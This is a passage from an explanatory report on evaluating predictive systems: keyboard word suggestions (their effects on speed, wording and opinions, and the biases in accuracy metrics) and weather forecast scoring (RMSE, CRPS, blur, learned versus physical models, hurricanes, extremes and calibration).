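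Copying tasks also leave out deciding what to say. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people compose emails with zero, one, three or six phrases suggested at a time by the language model GPT-2. Showing several phrases helped people come up with ideas but made them less efficient, and non-native speakers benefited more from more suggestions. The suggestions were whole phrases in a text editor, so the results do not directly apply to phone keyboards that suggest three single words.

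In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, people were more satisfied with the most accurate suggestions than with those at the other two accuracy levels, and found them less distracting, even though few people typed faster. In earlier work they cite, people valued assistance even when it impeded their performance. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that suggestions save time, although it may be good evidence that they make typing more pleasant.

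Engineers first developed word prediction for people whose disabilities made typing difficult. For someone who finds every key press painful or exhausting, fewer keystrokes can help even if typing is no faster. The evidence on whether prediction also saves these people time is mixed. Koester and Levine found in 1996 that it slowed down people with spinal cord injuries, even when they typed with a stick held in the mouth. Roy and colleagues cite this result but note that prediction has improved since then. They also cite a later study by Trnka and colleagues in which a better prediction algorithm did increase speed. Participants in that study achieved 93.6% of the keystroke savings available from the better algorithm, compared with 78.2% for the simpler one, which suggests that people rely more on predictions when the predictions are better.

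### Effects on what people write

A suggestion can also change which word a person types. If someone writing a restaurant review means to call the food "delicate" but taps "delicious" because the keyboard suggests it, the suggestion saves keystrokes but changes the meaning of the review.

Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, which found that people wrote more predictably when they used predictive text. In other experiments by Arnold and by Bhat, people wrote more positive reviews when the model favoured positive words, and more negative reviews when it favoured negative words.

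The closest test of ordinary single-word suggestions is *When Stereotypes GTG*, a study of gender stereotypes. Baumler and Daumé (2026) asked 414 people to write short stories in English. Some wrote without suggestions. The others saw up to three next words at a time, as on a phone, from a model that either followed stereotypes or contradicted them throughout each story. In a story about a doctor, one model would suggest "he" and the other "she". Other stories dealt with traits such as being untrustworthy.

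In some scenarios, suggestions that contradicted the stereotype significantly increased the share of stories that contradicted it. But people overrode these suggestions much more often than those that followed the stereotype. Baumler and Daumé found no scenario in which most stories contradicted the stereotype, even when every suggestion did. The effects on character traits were weaker and less consistent than those on the gender of people in particular occupations.

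They consider their result an upper limit on what removing bias from the model can achieve, because no company would release a keyboard that only contradicted stereotypes. That seems right for the scenarios they tested. The result also shows that single-word suggestions have limited influence on what people write. A writer who already has a male president in mind will mostly type "he", whatever the keyboard suggests. Suggestions probably matter more when the writer has no firm preference.

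Longer suggestions have more opportunity to move a text away from what the writer would have said. Baumler and Daumé describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in which writing with an AI system made people's texts more alike and moved them towards Western norms. Indian participants described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. A fluent, grammatical suggestion can still replace a detail that only the writer would have known.

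Jakesch and colleagues tested whether a writing assistant can also influence the opinions people express. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that argued for one side. They were more likely to argue for that side than people who wrote without suggestions. In two later experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that such suggestions also moved the attitudes people reported towards the assistant's position. Warning people about the bias did not prevent this.

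The warnings matter because a label would be the obvious and cheapest remedy. But the suggestions in these experiments came from large language models that the researchers had deliberately biased. A phone keyboard offers a word or two at a time, and nobody has set it to favour one side. Dhillon and colleagues, whose work Baumler and Daumé also summarise, found that paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions most. The opinion experiments are a reason to worry about writing assistants that finish whole sentences, but they are weak evidence about the keyboard in this report, which is more likely to affect wording than opinions.

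### Accuracy measured on influenced text

Even a small effect of suggestions on wording distorts the model's scores. Top-k accuracy measures how often the word a person enters is among the model's top k suggestions. A word counts as a correct prediction even if the person chose it because the model suggested it.

Let a be the share of cases in which the suggestions include the word that the person had in mind. In the remaining cases, let c be the share in which the person takes a suggested word instead. The measured accuracy is then

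measured accuracy = a + c · (1 − a)

Suppose one keyboard has a = 30% and c = 10%, which gives it a measured accuracy of 37%. A second keyboard predicts people's intended words better, with a = 33%, and its suggestions are less tempting, with c = 2%, but its measured accuracy is only 34.3%. An engineer who chose by top-3 accuracy would keep the first keyboard, although it predicts people's intended words less well and changes their words more often.

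The effect can also feed on itself. If people who would have written "lovely" accept "good", their messages contain "good" more often, and a model trained on those messages gives it a higher probability the next time. The model then becomes more accurate partly because its users have become more predictable. (Navigation data have a similar problem, since drivers who follow a satnav become part of the traffic it learns from.)

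It is hard to say how much this inflates real keyboard scores. Palin and colleagues cite a three-week field study of 30 people, in which those who used word prediction entered about 1.6% of their words with it. If that is typical, taps on suggestions could have altered at most 1.6% of these people's words, and many of the tapped words must have been the ones they wanted anyway. This limit varies a lot, since people who used some kind of help in the typing test itself picked 10% of their words from the suggestions. The limit also leaves out words that people read in a suggestion and then typed by hand. The inflation in any one test is probably small, but so are the improvements that keyboard engineers are trying to measure.

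Messages held back for testing have the same problem, because people also wrote them with a keyboard's suggestions in view. They may therefore favour a new model that resembles the old keyboard. An ordinary A/B test has a different weakness, since each group's messages reflect the suggestions that the group saw. A cleaner test would hide the suggestions from a randomly chosen group and score both models on what those people type. This would measure a, the share of intended words that a model anticipates, without the contribution of c. Comparing that group's wording with everyone else's would show how far the suggestions change what people write.

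### People the average hides

All the typing speeds above are averages over people who differ greatly. In the largest test, native English speakers averaged 37.8 words a minute, while people who never otherwise type in English averaged 25.6. People aged 10 to 19 averaged 39.6, and those in their fifties averaged 26.3. A keyboard that doesn't help a fast native speaker may still help someone searching for a word in a third language.

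The reverse also happens, and the usual tests are bad at detecting it. In the sentences that Palin and colleagues used, only about 1% to 2% of the words were missing from a standard vocabulary. They mention that the figure can be above 20% on Twitter, but assume that modern keyboards learn their owners' words. Alharbi and colleagues used phrases with a similarly low share of missing words. Such tests contain few of the surnames, place names, dialect words and switches between languages that keyboards are most likely to get wrong.

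Wrong corrections can be a large burden for the people they affect. For example, a keyboard might keep changing the surname Lare to "late". Typing the name and a space takes 1.65 seconds at average speed. Fixing the miscorrection usually adds 5.5 seconds, so the name takes more than four times as long. A person who mixes two languages may face this in every message, and someone who doesn't notice the change sends a message signed with the wrong name.

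An average over all users barely changes when typing gets much worse for a few of them. Suppose one user in a thousand has to undo ten extra corrections in every thousand words. Those users' words modified ratio, the share of words they change after entering them, rises by a full percentage point, but the average over everyone rises by only 0.001 points. If the average ratio is 5%, that is a relative change of 0.02%, far below the 0.1% that Google's engineers treat as significant. A new model could make typing much worse for this group and still pass the A/B test because of a tiny gain for everyone else. Engineers could look separately at the tenth of users with the highest ratio, without reading any messages.

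## How is a weather forecast scored, and how do learned models do?

A keyboard's suggestions can change the text that engineers later use to score it, but a forecast doesn't change the weather. Forecasters can also compare a learned model with a physical one on the same days' weather.

### Two ways of forecasting

Both kinds of model start from an analysis, a forecasting centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given moment. Instruments cover the globe unevenly, so the centre combines their observations with a recent short-range forecast that fills the gaps.

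A physical model works forward from the analysis by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates how the wind, pressure and temperature in each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats from the new values. The leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Scientists improve such models by finding better equations or approximations, or by running them on bigger computers. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *GraphCast* (2022) that a larger archive of past weather does not directly make these models more accurate.

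Most learned weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF that reconstructs past weather by applying one fixed method of analysis to decades of observations. GraphCast, for example, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Each state consists of 227 values, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for each of about a million grid points. The network condenses the grid to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points and passes information between them in 16 rounds, over short and long links, so that distant regions can affect one another. It then converts the result into a change at each grid point and adds that to the current state. A ten-day forecast chains 40 of these steps together.

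Errors in one step carry over into the next. The researchers therefore began by training GraphCast on single steps, then gradually increased the number to twelve, or three days of weather, and minimized the average squared error over all of them. The training data were 39 years of ERA5, from 1979 to 2017. Nobody gave the network an equation of motion. (Whether it picked up any physics along the way is a separate question.)

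### Scores for a single forecast

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's midday temperature in four towns. All figures are in °C.

| Town | Normal for the date | Today | Forecast for tomorrow | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| B | 12 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 14 | 12 | 11 | 12 |

Every forecast here is off by one degree, so the average squared error, or mean squared error (MSE), is 1. Forecasters usually report its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), because it is in degrees. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of four degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of one degree. For a global forecast, scientists also weight each grid point by the area it represents, because points on a latitude-longitude grid are closer together near the poles.

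The anomaly correlation measures whether the forecast has the right pattern of departures from normal. The forecast departures f′ are +2, +2, −1 and −3, and the actual departures o′ are +3, +1, −2 and −2:

anomaly correlation = Σ f′o′ / √(Σ f′² · Σ o′²) = 16 / √(18 · 18) = 0.89

A perfect pattern scores 1, and an unrelated one about 0. Subtracting the normal values first keeps a forecaster from getting a high correlation just by predicting that the tropics will be warmer than the poles. But the anomaly correlation ignores the size of the departures. If the model had forecast departures only half as large, the correlation would still be 0.89, but the MSE would rise from 1 to about 1.6.

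Skill compares an error with that of a baseline. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) computes it, in the *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), as

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

where e_b is the baseline's error and e_f the forecast's. The two usual baselines are climatology, which forecasts the normal value, and persistence, which forecasts that conditions will stay as they are. In the example, climatology has an RMSE of 2.12 and persistence one of 2.06, so the model's skill is 53% against the first and 51% against the second. The same forecast has a skill of 78% against climatology if one puts the MSE into the formula instead of the RMSE, which is worth checking before comparing two published figures. Persistence is usually the harder baseline to beat a few hours ahead, and climatology the harder one two weeks ahead.

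### A score for forecasts with a spread

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period that differ from one another, and their spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. The standard score for one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second term gives credit for spread. Without it, an ensemble could get the best expected score by putting all its members on one value in the middle.

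Suppose an ensemble for town A has two equally likely members, 11 and 13, and the outcome is 13. The members' average distance from the outcome is 1. Two random draws from the ensemble are equal half the time and differ by 2 the other half, so their average difference is also 1, and the CRPS is 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. The single forecast of 12 has no spread, so its CRPS is just its error, 1. If the outcome had been 12, the ensemble would still have scored 0.5, but the single forecast would have scored a perfect 0. A confident forecast scores better when it is right, but in the long run the CRPS is lowest when the forecast's probabilities match the real uncertainty.

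Forecasters also check an ensemble's calibration, the agreement between what it forecasts and what happens. One common test divides the typical spread of the members by the typical error of their average. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 means it is underconfident.

### Why squared error favours blurred forecasts

Suppose a storm will either hit a harbour with winds of 30 m/s or miss it and leave the air calm, and each is 50% likely. If the model forecasts a wind of x, its expected squared error is

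½x² + ½(30 − x)²

The slope of this expression is 2x − 30, which is zero at x = 15. A forecast of 15 m/s has an expected squared error of 225, compared with 450 for a forecast of either 0 or 30 m/s. The model with the best score therefore forecasts a wind speed that will not occur, and a harbour master who closes the port at 25 m/s gets no warning.

The same holds for any set of possible outcomes Y with mean m:

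E[(x − Y)²] = (x − m)² + Var(Y)

The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the first term is smallest when x = m. Training a model to minimize squared error therefore pushes its forecasts towards the average of all the futures that could follow from its input.

On a map, averaging shows up as blur. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in square A and none in the neighbouring square B.

| Forecast | Rain in A (mm) | Rain in B (mm) | MSE |
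| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right amount, wrong square | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Half the rain in each square | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as two errors, one where the forecast missed it and one where the forecast wrongly put it. The forecast in the top row is arguably the most useful of the three, since it at least shows that a 10 mm storm is nearby, but it has the worst score. A definite forecast of 10 mm in one square has a better expected score than an even spread only if the model has more than a 75% chance of choosing the right square. Even then, hedging would improve the expected score. At exactly 75%, putting 7.5 mm in the likelier square and 2.5 mm in the other lowers it from 25 to 18.75.

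The same position error produces a larger squared error for small weather features than for large ones. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares a weather pattern about 200 km from crest to crest with one of about 8,000 km. If a forecast puts each of them 50 km from its true position, the squared error is more than a thousand times larger for the smaller pattern, because 50 km is a quarter of its length and a negligible part of the larger one's.

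Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much blur is optimal. Suppose the actual departures from normal have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast departures have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then

MSE = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If the model can only reach a correlation of 0.6 for features of some size, realistic variability (σ = 1) gives an MSE of 0.80, but shrinking the features to 60% of their proper strength gives 0.64. Subich and colleagues trained a coarser version of GraphCast and watched this happen. At a scale of about 400 km, the network first smoothed the features heavily and then sharpened them again, partially, as it learned to predict them. They put the effective resolution of the standard model, roughly the smallest scale at which its forecasts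 still vary as much as real weather, at 1,250 km, although its grid points are at most 28 km apart.

Averaging also distorts quantities that users calculate from a forecast. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the east or the west, the average wind is zero, and so is the speed calculated from it. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found that GraphCast substantially underestimated wind speeds for this reason.

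The blur in GraphCast's forecasts is a defect, but it explains very little of the model's lead over HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast. Blurring can lower a forecast's squared error, which puts physical models at a disadvantage because their equations don't produce blurred forecasts. Lam and colleagues tested this effect by blurring the forecasts of both models, each by the amount that gave it the lowest error. GraphCast was still better on 88.0% of the measures they compared, down from 90.3% without the added blurring.

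### How to avoid the blur

A physical ensemble runs the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, often with small random changes to the physics as well. Each run, called a member, is a sharp and physically plausible forecast. If half the members show the storm reaching the harbour, the harbour master can read this as a 50% chance of 30 m/s winds. The average of the members is still blurred, but the harbour master doesn't have to use it.

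Doing the same with GraphCast doesn't work well, because a model trained on squared error produces a blurred forecast for every ensemble member. Engineers have therefore changed the training in two main ways.

GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, is a diffusion model, a type also used to generate images. For each 12-hour step, it starts with random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible next state of the weather, given the two previous states. Different noise produces a different forecast. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues show in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) that GenCast's individual forecasts stay sharp even 15 days ahead, whereas their average is blurred.

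The other way is to train on the CRPS. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes how ECMWF did this with its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The network receives random noise along with the weather data, so it can produce different forecasts from the same data. In training it makes two forecasts at a time, and the loss depends on how far they are from the outcome and from each other.

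The harbour example shows why this removes the incentive to blur. A network that always forecasts 15 m/s has a CRPS of 15 for either outcome. A network that forecasts 0 half the time and 30 the other half is also off by 15 m/s on average, but two of its forecasts differ by 15 m/s on average. CRPS subtracts half that difference, so the network's score is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. Training therefore favours the network that forecasts both possible outcomes.

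A network trained this way runs only once per step, while a diffusion model runs many times. Lang and Magnusson report that the network also gave more accurate forecasts than the diffusion model in ECMWF's tests. The ensemble's spread is too wide for a range of measures above the surface, probably because it starts from the same varied conditions as the physical ensemble, whose errors are larger. The CRPS scores each place separately, so it doesn't directly measure whether a storm's winds and its low pressure are in the same place.

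Subich and colleagues instead changed the training loss for a single forecast. They split the squared error at each scale into one part for errors in strength and another for errors in position, then changed the second part so that weakening a feature no longer reduces it. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the new loss is 0.80 for a forecast of realistic strength and 0.96 for one at 60% strength, so the blurred forecast now scores worse. After about 26 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) of further training with this loss, GraphCast's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, and it predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better. Such a sharp forecast will still misplace some storms, and ordinary squared error counts each misplaced storm twice.

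### GraphCast and GenCast against physical models

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 targets: 69 quantities (such as temperature at a given height), each forecast at 20 lead times up to ten days. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had the lowest weight in its training loss. When the two highest levels were excluded from the comparison, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. For the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, a standard headline measure, its error was about 7% to 14% lower.

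Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ENS, ECMWF's physical ensemble, and found that GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. The gains were largest for forecasts up to about five days ahead, where they were often between 10% and 30%.

In percentages like these, a lead of 1% counts as much as a lead of 20%. Many of the targets are also closely related. As Price and colleagues acknowledge, a model that predicts temperature well at one height will probably predict it well slightly higher up. The ranking may also differ for the most extreme events.

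The learned models started from ERA5 and the physical ones from ECMWF's operational analysis, so to make both tests fair, the researchers scored each model against its own kind of analysis. ERA5 can also include observations made after the time of the analysis. Its midnight analysis uses observations from up to nine hours later, so the researchers started the learned models only at times of day when ERA5 uses observations from no more than three hours later. Live forecasts can't start from ERA5, which ECMWF produces afterwards, so results from daily operation are better evidence than either test.

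### Learned models in daily operation

ECMWF began running the single-forecast version of AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July 2025, alongside its physical model, the IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that both versions have been better than their physical counterparts on most measures, at the surface and higher up, with errors typically 5% to 15% lower in the medium range. Their precipitation forecasts were about 10% better, making them as good as physical forecasts issued half a day to a day later.

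AIFS does not win everywhere. In tests covering a year up to March 2025, Lang and Magnusson found improvements of up to 25% for the ensemble, but it did worse than the physical ensemble for temperature about 16 km up and, compared with weather station readings, for wind near the ground. (National representatives who reviewed ECMWF's forecasts in October 2025 nevertheless noted that AIFS led for near-surface wind, especially over Europe, so the picture there is mixed.)

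The scores also depend on what the forecast is checked against. In the first days of a forecast, the AIFS ensemble can score worse than the physical one against the IFS analysis, but not against observations. This is probably because the physical forecast and the analysis both come from the IFS and so share some errors. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a similar reversal between two versions of the learned model. For wind and temperature about 1.5 km up, the version with the finer grid scored worse against the analysis but much better against observations.

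ECMWF replaced both versions of AIFS with a second generation on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave-height errors are about 10% lower than those of the new IFS. The single forecast is somewhat less smooth, and air now rises and sinks in the tropics at realistic speeds. These gains in realism "did not translate directly into better verification scores", so a team that looked only at scores might not have kept them.

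The same upgrade showed how much a learned model depends on a physical one. AIFS starts each forecast from the IFS analysis, which ECMWF was about to improve. When engineers gave the improved analysis to the old AIFS, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. The cause was distribution shift, since the network had been trained on analyses with different characteristics. Retraining solved most of the problem. According to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, mixing five months of the new data with the older data worked better than finishing the training on the new data alone.

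In December 2025 the US weather agency NOAA put three systems based on GraphCast into operation. AIGFS makes a single forecast, AIGEFS makes an ensemble of 31 members, and HGEFS combines AIGEFS with NOAA's physical ensemble. According to NOAA's announcement, reprinted by HSToday, AIGEFS extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the physical ensemble. According to Unofficial Networks (2025), HGEFS consistently represents uncertainty better than either ensemble alone. These are NOAA's own early results, and the baseline is its own physical system rather than ECMWF's.

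The savings in computing are much larger than the gains in accuracy. Carrier Management (2026) reports that, according to NOAA, one 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physical model. The learned ensemble uses 9% of the resources of its physical counterpart. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, whereas HRES took about an hour.

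Such figures leave out training, as TechSpot notes. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, or about 1.3 million chip-minutes, enough for at least 1.3 million ten-day forecasts. A centre that made only four forecasts a day would need almost 900 years to use as much computing on forecasts as it had on training, so for a single model, training uses most of the computing. Large ensembles would reach that point sooner because they run many forecasts each time. The figures also leave out the computing needed for the analysis. ECMWF also still needs the IFS for fine detail, because the IFS has a grid spacing of 9 km, compared with 31 km for AIFS.

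### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts are a useful test because an independent agency, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), scores them. After each season, the NHC reports the distance between every forecast position and the storm's actual position in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Its baseline, CLIPER5, uses the storm's current motion (persistence) and the behaviour of past storms (climatology), but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. The table shows average errors for the Atlantic in 2025.

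| Forecast | 48 hours ahead | 72 hours ahead | 120 hours ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPER5 (baseline) | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| NHC official forecast | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind (learned) | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| ECMWF (physical) | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US global model, GFS (physical) | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |

At 48 hours, these errors correspond to a skill of 78% for Google's model, 74% for the official NHC forecast and 59% for the GFS. The official forecast is hard to beat because its forecasters can look at all the models and correct for their known weaknesses. At 120 hours it was slightly more accurate than Google's model in the Atlantic but less accurate in the eastern Pacific, where the errors were 87.3 for Google's model and 111.9 for the official forecast.

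One season is a small sample. The Atlantic figures for 120 hours come from 59 forecasts, and many of those were made six hours apart for the same storm, so their errors are not independent. The comparison between Google and the NHC also does not fully separate machine skill from human skill, because 2025 was the first season in which NHC forecasters used such models in their daily work.

The lead has held so far in a second season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026 from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, Google's model had lower average track errors than every other publicly available model and the official forecast.

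Learned models differ much more in forecasting a hurricane's strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 ECMWF's learned model forecast tracks better than its physical one but had essentially no skill on intensity. The double penalty partly explains this. Blurring hardly affects the winds that steer a hurricane, which extend over thousands of kilometres, but it smooths out the strongest winds, which blow in a ring perhaps tens of kilometres across.

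ECMWF's physical model also had no skill on intensity in the Atlantic, so blur can't be the whole explanation. At 48 hours its average error was 24.3 knots, compared with 22.9 for a baseline that uses only climatology and persistence. Google's model had an error of 12.3 knots, slightly lower than the official forecast's 13.1, so a learned model can forecast both the track and the strength of a hurricane well.

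## Why do different scores rank the same weather models differently?

Most of the scores in the previous section average over every day of the year, and learned models do well on them. But forecasts matter most in extreme weather, and there researchers have reached opposite conclusions. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) found that ECMWF's physical model predicts record heat, cold and wind better than learned models do. Olivetti and Messori (2024) found that learned models did marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

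Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, investigated the conflict by scoring one set of forecasts in several ways. (Zhongwei Zhang is an author of both 2026 papers.)

### Missed records and false alarms

The comparison covers three learned models (GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Huawei's Pangu-Weather) and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. All four started from the same ECMWF analyses on 708 occasions in 2022 and forecast the weather one to ten days ahead. Biegert and colleagues counted a temperature as a heat record if it was higher than any in ERA5 for that place and month from 1979 to 2017. They left out the oceans and Antarctica. The table gives their heat percentages as cases per 1,000 records, where each record is one grid point at one time.

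| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES (physical) | 531 | 469 | 990 | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 | 69.9% | 49.8% |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 | 73.2% | 29.4% |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 | 81.6% | 49.8% |

HRES correctly forecast about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised almost nine times as many false alarms. It forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred, and roughly the right number of cold and wind records. The learned models forecast too few records of every type.

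Which model ranks best depends on how a score treats these two kinds of mistake. One score averages the squared error only over cases in which a record occurred. HRES generally came first on this score for heat, cold and wind, whatever the lead time.

Another score, the threshold-weighted squared error, covers all cases but counts only errors that involve a record. Let x be the forecast and y the outcome, both in degrees above the old record (negative if below it).

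| Case | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Record forecast, record occurs | (x − y)² |
| Missed record | y² |
| False alarm | x² − 2xy |
| No record forecast, none occurs | 0 |

Suppose the old record is 35 °C. A forecast of 33 °C for a day that reaches 37 °C misses the record and scores 4. A forecast of 37 °C for a day that reaches 33 °C is a false alarm and scores 4 + 8 = 12. Both forecasts are off by four degrees, but the false alarm's penalty is three times as large. On this score, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally did best. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total for heat records, and the record-only score excludes them.

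### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on the cases in which a record occurred can favor a model that predicts records too often. Suppose a town has five floods in 100 days. Anna warns of a flood on ten days and catches four of the five. Ben warns of a flood every day. If the town judges them only on the days when it flooded, Ben was right every time and Anna was wrong once. Over all 100 days, Anna was wrong seven times (one missed flood and six false alarms) and Ben was wrong 95 times.

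Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named and simulated the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They compared a perfect forecaster, who uses all available information, with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 standard deviations to each perfect forecast. Across all cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

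The dilemma is real for anyone whose work gets attention only after something has gone wrong, because a forecaster who expects to be judged that way has good reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop where people ask whether the sales forecast was any good when the strawberries run out by midday. A more serious example is the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the lack of a warning, and the scientists were not cleared until 2015.

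Evaluators can avoid this problem by grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by looking at every day Ben warned of a flood. They can also fix a threshold in advance and use a score that counts false alarms, but they then have to decide how much a false alarm should count. The factor of three above comes from the mathematics of squared error, and Biegert and colleagues warn against reading it as a ratio of real costs.

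### Information and calibration

A forecast can score badly because it contains little information or because it needs correcting before use. Suppose the highest temperatures on three days are 30, 34 and 38 °C. One forecaster predicts 27, 31 and 35, and another predicts 34 every time. Their mean squared errors are similar, at 9.0 and 10.7. But anyone who notices that the first forecaster is always three degrees too low can add three degrees and get perfect forecasts, whereas no correction would improve the second forecaster's predictions.

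Biegert and colleagues separate the two causes with the formula

average score = uncertainty − information + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score, here 10.7, of someone who always forecasts the average outcome. The other two terms come from recalibrating the forecasts, which means replacing each one with the average outcome that followed forecasts like it. The method also requires that a higher forecast never gets a lower replacement. Information is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than always forecasting the average, and miscalibration is how much recalibration improved the score. The first forecaster's score is 10.7 − 10.7 + 9.0 = 9.0, and the second's is 10.7 − 0 + 0 = 10.7.

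When they applied this to the threshold-weighted score, they found that the four models contained roughly the same amount of information about records, although Pangu-Weather consistently had the least. The models differed mainly in calibration. HRES's miscalibration rose sharply with lead time and became much larger than that of any learned model. On another score, which recalibrates all the forecasts first, neither HRES nor the learned models scored consistently better.

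This makes the disagreement over records less dramatic, because a weather service can correct poor calibration with statistics, while missing information requires a better model. "Calibrated" here means only that each forecast equals the average of the outcomes that could follow. Training on squared error pushes a model toward that average. A single run of a physical model such as HRES isn't meant to be an average, which partly explains HRES's poor calibration.

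Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that single forecasts of such different types are not comparable, so they compare ensembles instead. They tested two learned ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the learned ensembles' probabilities scored 24% and 21% better than the physical ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles.

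Wessel and colleagues also corrected the physical ensemble with a standard statistical method. The share of records hotter than all of its members fell to between 9% and 16%, about as low as for the learned ensembles. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and its probabilities for record heat were only 14% better than the uncorrected ones. So poor calibration explains much of why the physical ensemble did worse on heat records, but the learned ensembles still have an advantage. Station observations confirmed the results, though they cover only heat and a single year.

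Correction can also remove a physical model's lead. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares ECMWF's physical and learned ensembles at weather stations. Without correction, the learned ensemble's CRPS was 4.6% worse than the physical ensemble's for forecasts one day ahead. After correction, more than 70% of the stations showed no statistically significant difference, and the learned ensemble led in the tropics.

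Biegert and colleagues attribute HRES's success on the record-only score to its forecasting records more often, whereas learned models make hedged forecasts. That explanation seems incomplete, because a hedged forecast can score better even when the score ignores false alarms. In the harbour from the previous section, a storm with winds of 30 m/s arrives half the time and the air is otherwise calm. On storm days, a model that always forecasts 15 m/s has a squared error of 225. A model that forecasts 30 m/s on a random half of all days has a squared error of zero on half the storm days and 900 on the rest, for an average of 450.

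HRES must therefore have some other advantage. For heat records over land, it may do better simply because it forecasts temperatures that are too high. It forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred, while in Wessel and colleagues' test for the same year, ECMWF's ensemble forecast only about two-thirds as many as occurred. When a record occurred, HRES was above the ensemble's average more than 80% of the time, whereas a randomly chosen member should be above it about half the time. For cold and wind, HRES forecast about the right number of records, so it may have had better information at short lead times or benefited from how the forecasts were checked.

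### Why the earlier studies disagreed

HRES led in Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues' study because they scored only the records that occurred, and it loses that lead once false alarms count. Olivetti and Messori also scored only the extremes that occurred, so this choice can't explain why their result differed.

The likeliest explanation is that they studied less extreme weather. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and recommend separating extremes that have precedents in the training data from records, which don't. Thirty-nine years of data contain about 14,000 days, so a network sees some 700 examples of the hottest 5% of days at each place. It sees no example there of a temperature above the record. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that learned models mostly beat HRES over all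 cases but lost on records, with errors that grew as the margin over the old record increased. (Whether a learned model can forecast storms stronger than any it trained on is a related question for a later section.)

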